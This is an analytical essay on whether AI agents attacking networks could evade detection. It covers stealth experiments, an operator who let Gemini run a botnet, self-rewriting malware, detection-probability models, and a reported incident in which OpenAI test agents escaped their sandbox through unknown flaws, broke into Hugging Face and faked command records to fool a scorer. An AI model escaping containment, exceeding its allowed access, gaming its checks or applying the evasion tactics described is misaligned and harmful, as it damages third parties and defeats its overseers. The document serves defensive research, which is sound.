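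Even with these reservations, the results suggest that an agent would struggle to stay hidden, because it would have to act discreetly many times in a row. An agent that stayed discreet in 85% of tasks would get through ten tasks without a lapse about 20% of the time. At the overall rate of 64%, it would do so about 1% of the time. The real chance would depend heavily on the kind of work, since agents always lapsed in some tasks and never in others.

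### Agents with instructions to be stealthy

In experiments, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and avoid leaving evidence. But the agent scanned machines for open services and guessed passwords in large numbers, which set off thousands of alerts.

Unlike the replication tests, these experiments also had a second AI agent defending the network. It had a 30-minute head start and access to the monitoring tools, and ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. The two most realistic networks came from a company that runs cyber exercises for governments and armed forces. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency.

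| Network | Defending model | Time until defender noticed | Machines the attacker took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | Never | 0 of 15 |

A defender's clearest success was on the healthcare and government network. The monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, and the defending agent had shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to bypass the block.

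But noise helps defenders only if they are looking in the right place. On the same network, alias2-mini watched the internal machines while the attacker scanned the mail servers at the edge, and it noticed nothing for more than four and a half hours. Strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. In the technology company, alias2-mini noticed the attacker sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it left the monitoring system's default passwords unchanged, and the attacker took over most of the machines.

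These times aren't comparable with Mandiant's figures for human intruders, because the defending agents had nothing else to do and knew the network in detail. Each row in the table also comes from a single run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't compare the attacker with one that had no instructions about stealth, so the instructions may have made it somewhat quieter. They caution that such a noisy attacker probably made the defenders look better than a quiet one would have.

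Agents do better at some narrower parts of hiding. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could usually get a program past commercial endpoint protection, the security software on individual computers, without the software blocking it. The study did not count alerts, so a defender might still have noticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

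### A person who let an AI run a botnet

The operator known as bandcampro used Google's Gemini CLI to control eight computers in a dental clinic, a botnet halfway between human-run and AI-run. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes the case from 200 session logs dated 19 March to 21 April 2026. Over that month, the operator wrote 11% of the words and Gemini wrote the rest. The operator typed requests in everyday Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and Gemini turned them into commands.

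The agent was most useful for recovering from trouble. It had written a plain-language guide to how the old server worked, so it could set up a new one in six minutes. Everything needed to know how to run the operation fitted into three text files totalling about 5 KB, and another capable agent could probably use them to rebuild it. TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but achieve less when an operator can rebuild faster than defenders respond. The agent could also change file names and other details on request, so signatures based on them would soon go out of date.

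It helped much less with concealment. Some files had names resembling Windows components, but TrendAI found no attempt to disguise the code itself. The hijacked computers also contacted the server at fixed intervals, a pattern defenders could look for whatever the files were called.

The same person used Gemini to run a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, posing as an American veteran. TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that the operator left the new posting program running unattended, probably while asleep. The program posted every 20 minutes throughout the night, and Russian slang got into the English posts. Working without rest is supposed to be one of an agent's advantages, but it was a mistake here because a real American veteran would have stopped posting to sleep.

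Gemini then added a schedule with a quiet period at night, which the program could keep to without anybody having to remember. But the operator, not the agent, had noticed the problem. An agent without a human supervisor would have to notice for itself that its behaviour looked odd to others.

In May 2026 TrendAI came across the operator's infrastructure, which had accidentally exposed the complete working environment. The command server kept its data only in memory, so investigators would have found little on it after a shutdown. That precaution became mostly useless once TrendAI had the agent's logs, which covered a month of work, including building the server. At the operator's request, Gemini had also saved access credentials in one file and a list of the tools it had set up in another.

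### What agents write down about an operation

Talos collected many such logs and memory files from machines where people had used AI programs. One set seems to come from bandcampro, because the instructions that Talos quotes from it closely match those that TrendAI found. They included a username and the locations of files with stolen credentials.

In another case no conversations survived, but Talos could reconstruct much of the operation from the operator's instruction file for the AI. The file described how the tools stole passwords and keys, referred to a list of 90 million web addresses, and mentioned that the user dictated in French. A third person was trying to have an AI fix an attack program for what seemed to be nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. Investigators can learn a lot from records like these about an operation's methods and targets, and often what language the operator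 speaks, but they won't necessarily find a name. A missing name would matter less for an AI-run network, since there might not be a person to identify.

One of the operations was close to autonomous. A Spanish speaker had given an agent the character of a criminal hacker called Alex, along with its own memory and standing instructions. The agent recorded in its diary that it had vandalised the name of a victim's chatbot and watched how the victim's payment channel reacted. An agent may have no need to boast, but this vandalism was just as conspicuous, and perhaps the agent did it because it was playing the part it had been given.

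An agent's carelessness exposed the operation that Unit 42 described on 30 July 2026. The operator, a Chinese speaker, had taken some precautions, such as emptying folders of attack tools after use and turning off conversation storage in one AI program. The main agent combined the DeepSeek model with a framework called Hermes Agent and took orders through Telegram. Following one order, it started a file server in the operator's home directory, which made everything there public, including passwords for online services, target lists and logs of the agent's own attacks. A researcher at Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could see the operator "testing and trying various attacks". Unit 42 concluded that the agent had produced evidence that a person doing the work by hand would not have.

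Servers left open by mistake have exposed other criminals who used AI. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes one such server, from an operation that used Claude Code and OpenClaw and had more than 900 successful attacks. Rapid7 followed an alert on a victim's computer to an open directory that showed how an attacker was using generative AI. People made this mistake long before they had AI agents, so only the Unit 42 case is clear evidence that an agent was less careful than its user.

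These cases also have the same selection effect as the record of human operators, since anybody who deleted all their logs would not be in Talos's collection.

A network with no human operator wouldn't need to keep conversations for anybody to read. But any notes its copies kept for themselves would probably be on hijacked machines, whose owners could hand them over to the police.

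## Does adapting in real time favour the hider or the searcher?

Kimwolf's devices all ran much the same program and looked up the same domains, so investigators could search for the devices. An AI agent could write a different program for every device and change its behaviour whenever something went wrong. Defenders would then lose many of the patterns they rely on. But an agent finds out what works by trying things, and its failed attempts can expose it.

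### Why detection needs repetition

A signature is useful only if the same pattern turns up again. Defenders have to capture a malicious program, identify a distinctive part of it and send that pattern to other security products. If 10,000 devices run the same program, one captured copy can lead defenders to all of them. But the signature finds only the device the copy came from if every device runs its own version with no distinctive part in common.

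Behavioural methods also depend on regularity, though not on identical code. Some profile a known group of intruders by the tools it prefers and the order in which it works. Analysts build these profiles over many break-ins, and they fail if the group never does the same thing twice. Other methods describe what is normal on a network. An office computer that suddenly contacts 500 others stands out, even if no intruder has ever done that before. Varying its behaviour doesn't help an agent evade these methods, because it has to stay within what is normal. Variation may even hurt, since a program that exists on only one computer in the world is itself unusual.

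Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that the more an attacker varies its actions, the less likely any one action is to set off an alarm or recur often enough for anyone to profile it. They expect AI agents to vary their actions in this way and to blend in with the legitimate agents that organisations increasingly use to administer their computers. Their May 2026 report sets this out as one of three challenges.

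Attackers may also divide their work among several companies' models, as somebody did in the attack on the Mexican government. The report cites a study in which Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus produced malicious code in 43% of cases when researchers divided the work between them, compared with 3% when researchers used either model alone.

The remaining challenge is scale, since agents could attack many organisations at once with equal care. Human attackers have had to save their most careful work for a few targets, and security teams have relied on this when deciding which alerts to examine closely. The groups through which defenders share warnings also often cover only one industry or country. Scale and spreading would be problems even if agents never varied their methods. They also make variation harder to notice, because a company that sees one odd event can't tell that a hundred others have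 each seen a different one.

### What changes and what stays the same

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an early attempt at this kind of adaptation. PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, was a malicious program that contacted Google's Gemini model while running. One version asked Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it.

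PROMPTFLUX was an experiment. In one version, its author had switched off the function that would have replaced the code, and Google found no sign that the program could break into a device. Google then disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Malware that alters itself with each new infection is much older than language models, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that writing it used to take specialist skill. They expect AI to make the ability to alter itself a standard feature of malware.

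Even a program that rewrites itself has to keep some things the same. Each new version of PROMPTFLUX had to contain the same access key for Gemini and the same instructions for the next rewrite, or the rewriting would have stopped. The program also had to contact Google every hour. A defender could have looked for the key or the hourly request instead of the code that changed.

An agent with its own model wouldn't need a key, but it would need processing power. At the speed Anthropic's researchers measured on TV boxes, a network as large as Kimwolf could produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day. That is enough to rewrite a 2,000-token program on each of two million devices about once a day, if the network did nothing else.

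Later tools have the same mixture of changing and fixed parts. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, an experimental program that uses Gemini to generate the code it needs to download more malware. People have already used ARTEX, an open-source framework that manages a team of AI agents, to help them break into real organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, such frameworks can write single-use attack code, and they adjust their tactics to the target's responses. But they also leave recognisable identifiers, and Google has deployed detection rules for ARTEX.

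The attack code may be new each time, but the same framework produces it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's analysts think such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and expect them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

### Human operators adapt too

Kimwolf's operators changed how their bots found the command server after XLab redirected some of the bots. The Russian state group APT28 also revised its tools while using them. In 2025 it attacked Ukraine with PROMPTSTEAL, a program that used a language model to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that later copies had better-disguised code and a different command channel. The program's developers, rather than the language model, seem to have made these changes.

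An agent could respond faster than a human botnet operator and, with enough copies, attend to far more machines. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents fixed problems as they arose and switched between internet addresses without human intervention.

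How much this speed is worth depends on how fast the defenders are. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a simple model of the race. Suppose that an intruder has to overcome n barriers and needs an average time τ for each, while defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ. The chance of overcoming all the barriers before discovery is

e^(−λτn)

With five barriers and λτ = 1, this chance is 0.7%. It rises to 61% if the attacker becomes ten times faster, and falls back to 0.7% if the defenders speed up as much.

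Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts that AI will speed everything up. Network scans are already automatic, and a file can't travel faster than the connection allows. Defenders can also slow an attacker down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords or by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Every failed try is a chance to be seen

Adapting requires trying, and trying is risky if defenders can see the failures. Take a single barrier, such as a login page. Let s be the chance that one try succeeds, and d the chance that defenders detect a try that fails. If a failure goes undetected, the attacker is back where it started and can try again. The chance P of eventually getting past the barrier undetected is therefore

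P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

The first term covers success on the first try, and the second covers an undetected failure followed by a fresh start. Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If an attacker has a chance P of getting past one barrier undetected, the chance of getting past n barriers of the same kind is P^n. For an attacker who keeps trying and succeeds on one try in ten, the chance of getting past five barriers undetected is about 65% if defenders detect 1% of failed tries, and about 16% if they detect 5%.

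| Failures that defenders detect | One barrier, s = 10% | Five barriers, s = 10% | Five barriers, s = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 92% | 65% | 95% |
| 5% | 69% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% | 62% |

An attacker that improvises well enough to succeed half the time can withstand defenders who would usually catch a clumsier one. Improvisation that only produces more tries is much less useful, because each failed try risks detection. On a TV box that nobody monitors, however, that risk is practically zero, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

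Some of the trial and error also happens where defenders can't see it. Help Net Security reports that Google found a server running exploit_agent, a system that compares web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update fixed, then writes an attack and launches it. The owner of a vulnerable website can't see any of this until the attack arrives.

### How many attackers can a set of defences withstand?

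Because the bots in today's botnets all try the same thing, Lohn argues, a million tries are worth little more than one. Agents that each thought up their own attack would be much more dangerous. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through all of them is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach, while a million attacks would almost certainly produce one. With 25 such defences, even a million attacks would have less than a 0.1% chance. Each extra defence multiplies the number of attacks needed by about 2.3, so attackers have to multiply their efforts to keep up with defenders who add defences slowly.

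Lohn then adds the risk of detection for attackers who keep trying until they have broken through every barrier. The formula for P covers the same situation, but Lohn assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times, which is 45 for five barriers and a 10% chance of success per attempt. The chance of escaping detection is then (1 − d)^45, or 64% if defenders detect 1% of failures and 10% if they detect 5%. The formula for P gives 65% and 16%.

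The results differ because some attackers are lucky. One may get through after 15 failures and another after 90, and the first is much more likely to go undetected. Using the average number of failures ignores this variation, which matters a great deal when there are many attackers. In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take an average of 20 tries each to break, and defenders detect 5% of failures. Lohn calculates a chance of less than 5% that any attacker gets through. But the formula for P gives each attacker a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so on average four or five would succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

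Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Defenders would need 22 defences instead of 15 to bring the chance of a breach below 5%, which is still a small increase given so many attackers. If they kept the 15 defences and detected 10% of failures, the chance would fall from 99% to about 1%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw on Lohn's work to argue that a barrier can be worth having even if it never stops anyone permanently, because each new attempt gives defenders another opportunity to find the attacker.

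Few targets have 15 separate defences, though. Lohn points out that a service exposed to the internet may have only one or two, and many of the TV boxes that Kimwolf captured accepted commands without a password.

### When the attacker learns

In the formula for P, the tenth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. This roughly fits a bot that guesses passwords from a long list, but not an agent that reads an error message, works out what went wrong and tries something better.

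Lohn considers an extreme case in which an attacker always fails once at each barrier and then knows exactly how to get past it, so it fails only five times across five barriers. If defenders detect 5% of failures, this attacker has a 77% chance of getting through undetected, compared with 16% for one that does not learn. If the chance of success at each barrier instead starts at 10% and doubles after every failure until success is certain, the attacker's chance of getting through undetected is 58%. Even modest learning therefore removes much of the protection suggested by the formula.

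Copies of an agent could also learn from each other. Lohn's model leaves this out because separate attackers who share too widely risk being overheard by defenders. Copies that work towards the same goal have more to gain from sharing, and in Anthropic's tests, notes from earlier copies made later ones considerably more successful. Defenders might then catch one copy too late to stop the others from using what it had learned. But copies have to communicate to share notes, which leaves additional traces.

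Defenders learn as well. In Lohn's model, they repair all the broken defences whenever they discover an attacker. The model doesn't count the benefit that a new password or software update would also shut out other attackers using the same way in. This could be a serious setback for copies of an AI agent that share their discoveries, because they would probably depend on the same ways in.

### Twenty contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

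Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, let AI attackers and AI defenders respond to each other in 20 contests of about six hours each. They reused the technology company's network and the healthcare and government network from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with the same attacking and defending models and the same head start for the defender. This time they instructed the attacker to behave like one of five state-backed hacking groups, such as APT28 or North Korea's Lazarus Group.

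| | Technology company | Healthcare and government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contests | 10 | 10 |
| Contests the defender lost | 10 | 0 |
| Contests in which the defender noticed the attacker | 7 | 6 |
| Time until the defender noticed | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Contests in which the defender never noticed | 3 | 1 |
| Contests without a detection time for other reasons | 0 | 3 |

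The paper's text mentions only three undetected attackers, but the detailed results list four. If we count those four as slower than all the others, the median time to detection was about 35 minutes. The defender's record on the healthcare and government network was also slightly worse than the table suggests. One contest ended in a draw after a console crashed, and in another the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

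Noticing the attacker early made little difference. In the contest with the fastest detection, after eight minutes, the attacker still took over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. On the healthcare and government network, one attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the defender noticing, but took over nothing.

Those 80,000 guesses also show a weakness in the formula for P, which uses a single value of d for the whole network. If each guess had carried even a 0.01% risk of detection, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed would have been about 1 in 3,000. More probably, the defender wasn't looking in the right place, so further failures added little risk. Failed attempts may be easy to see in one part of a network and invisible in another, and an agent that found an unmonitored part could keep trying there.

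According to Balassone and colleagues, the layout of the network decided who won. The technology company's network let an intruder move easily between machines, while internal barriers on the other network kept attackers at its edge. Passwords that nobody had changed also mattered. In eight of the ten contests on the technology company's network, the attacker used one to take control of Velociraptor, a program that security staff use to monitor and manage computers. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration.

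These attackers were otherwise noisy, like the agents in earlier tests. But they had found an inconspicuous way to control machines by misusing administrators' tools that were already there, and nobody had told them to. Human intruders also do this, so the idea isn't new to defenders. In these contests, the most effective defence was to change the passwords before the attacker arrived.

The defenders' improvisations sometimes helped the attacker. One defender ran a script to secure Windows computers and left a readable password, which the attacker found and used. Another caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively, and a third locked itself out.

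### Recognising an opponent by style

Analysts often attribute a break-in to a particular group by its habits. Balassone and colleagues tested whether five AI attackers instructed to imitate different groups would have different habits. In all 20 contests, the attackers began by scanning for machines, listing the services running on them and guessing passwords. Their behaviour differed only later, and mostly when an attacker got far into the network.

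In the contests on the technology company's network, 55% to 80% of each attacker's techniques also appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone could use an agent to make an attack look like the work of another country's hackers. The percentages are limited evidence for this, because the groups' profiles overlap and an attack could match several. The identical openings are a clearer problem for attribution, because an analyst who saw only those couldn't have told the five apart.

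The identical openings are useful to investigators who want to find AI agents and don't need to know which group is behind them. The attackers could have varied their first moves but didn't, which is evidence against the expectation that agents will vary too much for defenders to profile, at least when nobody has told them to vary. However, all the main contests used the same attacking model and the same harness (the software around the model), so agents built differently may open differently.

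Pasquini and colleagues show that the harness can also reveal an agent. Their decoy services could already identify many models by their writing. To identify the harness, some decoys delayed their reply to measure how long the agent's software would wait. Others checked whether the software hid passwords from the model or sent several requests at once. With these clues, the researchers picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

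An agent may rewrite its attack code for every machine and still run all its copies in the same harness. Investigators could then link break-ins that seemed unrelated, provided few other people used the same combination of model and harness. They still wouldn't know who started the agent or whether anyone was in charge of it.

### What searchers gain from AI

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose five measures for defenders: identifiers for AI agents, automated sorting of alerts, decoys built for agents, a standard format for reporting attacks, and an international exchange for sharing those reports. Researchers have tested the sorting and the decoys much more than the rest.

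Sorting alerts matters because security teams can't read them all. One study that the report cites found that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never look at 67% of them. In the formula for P, a failure counts as undetected if nobody reads the alert it raises. Suppose that 15% of an attacker's failures raise an alert and staff read a third of all alerts. Then d is 5%, and an attacker with a 10% success rate has a 16% chance of getting past five barriers undetected. If an AI system read every alert and always recognised the real attacks, d would be 15% and the attacker's chance would fall to 1.4%.

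Real systems are less reliable than that, but they help. In controlled tests, analysts with AI assistance finished their investigations 45–61% faster and made fewer errors. In a simulated exercise, another system halved the number of alerts people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. These figures don't measure how well AI would sort alerts from an agent that was adapting to it. Attackers have already begun to target such systems. FRUITSHELL, a malicious program that Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen in real operations, contains text meant to get it past security products that use language models.

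To detect AI agents in the real world, Palisade Research added two tests to an ordinary decoy machine. It hid instructions in the machine's text to run a command that no human or conventional bot would be likely to run, and it timed whether visitors answered faster than a person could. By early 2026 the decoy had received more than 21 million connection attempts. Only 14 seemed to come from AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of those. The decoy covered only a small part of the internet, so the low count didn't prove that such agents were rare everywhere.

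Amazon's much larger network of decoys captured records from ARTEX agents in criminal campaigns between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. In the most prominent campaign, agents stole access keys for AI models and used them to run the inference they needed to steal more. An agent that supported itself this way would have a strong reason to go after anything that looked like a key, so defenders could leave fake keys for it to find.

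*Rouxii* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which traps exploited weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory, and reportedly protected all 11 practice machines. But agents can learn to recognise decoys. According to Pasquini and colleagues, giving one agent a list of clues raised its success at identifying common open-source decoys from 19% to 97%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that once a popular framework includes such a check, all its users have it immediately. Defenders can respond by building unfamiliar decoys and testing them on their own agents, as Pasquini and colleagues did.

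An attacker that suspects a decoy may also slow down. *Rouxii* cites a study of 130 professional security testers in which those warned about possible deception made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were decoys. It is still unclear whether AI agents react the same way. An agent might check every machine more carefully, but the extra checks would take time and could leave more traces.

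Identifiers would do little to expose a hidden agent directly, because an agent on hijacked machines wouldn't carry one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept this, but they expect identifiers to help defenders recognise legitimate agents, so that other automated activity stands out. This would work only if a large share of legitimate agents carried identifiers.

The reporting format and the exchange were also still proposals in May 2026, but defenders already share some information about agents. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that on 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which included the attackers' methods and technical traces to look for. Such a warning is useful because many attackers use the same framework. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. If an agent built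 its own tools, organisations would have fewer common traces to look for.

Shared warnings also take time. The FBI's alert came about three months after the first attacks it mentioned. The Vanguard USA reports that one group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, so a campaign at that speed could end long before such a warning arrived.

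## Would spreading through unknown flaws make an AI harder to find?

A zero-day gets an intruder past defences that rely on signatures. But once inside, an agent still has to look around, collect passwords, reach other machines and keep in touch with its other copies. It does these things in much the same way whether it got in through a zero-day or an unchanged password.

### What an unknown flaw hides

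Suppose a company's router has a flaw that only one attacker knows about. Breaking in through it may leave a log entry, but no security product has a pattern for recognizing it. If the attacker then uses the router to try passwords on 500 office computers, any monitoring on those computers will react as it would to anyone else trying passwords.

A zero-day therefore hides an intruder best where nobody monitors what happens after the break-in, as on the network equipment where BRICKSTORM hid. Kutscher notes that espionage groups can use routers and the gateways through which staff connect from outside to read passwords in passing traffic, so they may never need to touch a monitored computer. Such devices have little storage, though, so they would be a poor place to keep a model's weights. An agent could use one to relay or read traffic, but would have to run somewhere else.

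Kutscher advises defenders to rely less on lists of known traces and more on departures from normal behaviour, such as unusual bulk requests or unauthorised access to network equipment. They may have to react quickly. Among human criminals, one group often breaks in and hands over to another, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so recognising the break-in now gives defenders much less warning.

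### Why attackers use zero-days sparingly

Every use of a zero-day risks revealing it. The target may be a decoy, or the attack may crash a program and lead somebody to investigate. The software's maker can then fix the flaw, and defenders can search their old logs for the same attack. A human operator with one expensive flaw has good reason to save it for valuable targets rather than use it on a million cameras.

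An agent that could keep finding new flaws would lose much less each time. Suppose that each use has a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, and that an agent wants to enter 1,000 machines. If it uses the same flaw every time, the chance that the flaw is still secret at the end is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If the agent uses 20 flaws on 50 machines each, the chance that all 20 stay secret is also 37%, because the total number of break-ins is the same. But each discovery leads defenders to 50 machines instead of 1,000, and the agent still has 19 other ways in. On average, it would lose only about one of its 20 flaws.

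A large supply of flaws wouldn't help as much if the agent behaved the same way on every machine, because investigators could then search for that behaviour.

Human attackers also use zero-days more often than this argument about restraint might suggest. Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that on average attackers first used a flaw a week before its maker released a fix. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws, old or new, in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated.

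The average doesn't measure how often break-ins precede a fix. If attackers used nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though only one of the ten was a zero-day. The average also can't include flaws that attackers are using undetected. And it describes attacks on organisations, whereas the operators of Mirai and Kimwolf built enormous botnets without needing unknown flaws in the devices they captured.

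### How OpenAI noticed its own agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. These incidents are the closest we have to field evidence on how quickly people notice an autonomous agent. In OpenAI's case, the agents used previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Many agents responded by looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to have no open internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful information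 about the test.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several chances to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who noticed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI | Nothing that stopped the agents |
| 27 June | A scan for open network ports | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff linked it to the test and let the test continue |
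| 5 July | An overloaded package server | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Staff took the server offline and closed the flaw |
| By 13 July | Several security signals that together pointed to a break-in | Hugging Face | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

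The use of an unknown flaw was not among these signs. On 26 June agents used one to gain administrator control of the package server, and the port scan set off the alarm a day later. Eight days after that, the agents exposed themselves by sending the server so many requests that it stopped working.

The alarm of 27 June was prompt, and the staff who investigated it correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. But they advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The agents' job was to attack software, so staff could easily find an innocent explanation for an alert about an attack.

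Closing the flaw didn't keep the agents in for long either. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through another unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they also rebuilt their message board using a completely different method. The leaders responsible for incident response had dealt with the first flaw but not with what the agents did after using it, and OpenAI says they had not understood the importance of the agents' communication with each other.

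This time OpenAI took 11 days to notice. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the later technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned actions against OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had already shut the agents out and published a notice about the break-in.

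### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sorts security alerts connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. That is much shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases. But OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator control over several groups of servers.

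noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a fuller account that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Several layers of its defences had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts didn't get a high enough priority, and nobody put them together in time. The agents carried out about 44% of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had cost it time.

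The agents' command channel ran entirely through public services, including Hugging Face's own public datasets, so investigators had little to seize and a list of malicious domains would not have exposed it. Much of the traffic was encoded, and a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually identified. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path.

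AI also helped the defenders catch up. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic later used in its replication test.

After the break-in, Elastic, which sells security software, wrote that the agents' path through Hugging Face was familiar and that its rules already covered such behaviour. This supports the view that defenders can still see the steps that follow a zero-day. But Hugging Face's tools had also produced signals, and a rule is not enough if nobody acts on the alert in time.

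On 16 July Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it. Four days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own, after finding Hugging Face passwords among files they had stored in somebody else's online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server. An agent that ran its own weights on hijacked machines might leave similar links between victims, but there might be no company running it that could confirm them.

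### Were the agents trying to hide?

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only very rarely about hiding from people. When agents considered altering records of their actions, the purpose was usually to fool an automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all apparently small tests.

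There were a few signs of something closer to ordinary concealment. One agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a dull, innocent description. Another considered keeping a method of attack to itself for a while, partly so that it wouldn't be fixed. Human attackers save their zero-days for the same reason, but this was unusual among the agents. Most shared what they found with everybody on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

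Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it misled them or that they missed better examples of deception.

An agent that hides only from security software may escape people's notice too, because a security team mostly sees what that software selects.

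The agents also didn't inform on each other. Quarrels and informants helped investigators name Kimwolf's alleged operators, but in about 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six cases in which one considered it. Some saw no way to do so, and others thought it wasn't their job. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most joined in anyway.

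The end of the attack is also limited evidence that the defenders could stop it, because activity had fallen considerably before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Nobody knows how long the attack would otherwise have continued.

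### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

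An attacker doesn't always need an unknown flaw, even when its target is a real organisation. TechTarget's *Protecting your business from rogue bots* reports that one model published a malicious program in PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. In another case, a model got in through weak passwords and access points that required no login.

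Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's service, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. TechTarget gives the dates on which Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases, but not when or how anyone first detected the break-ins. The disclosures came soon after OpenAI's, so the companies may have found some cases by searching their records once they knew what to look for. If so, the models had gone unnoticed at the time, but the disclosure dates aren't enough to prove that this happened.

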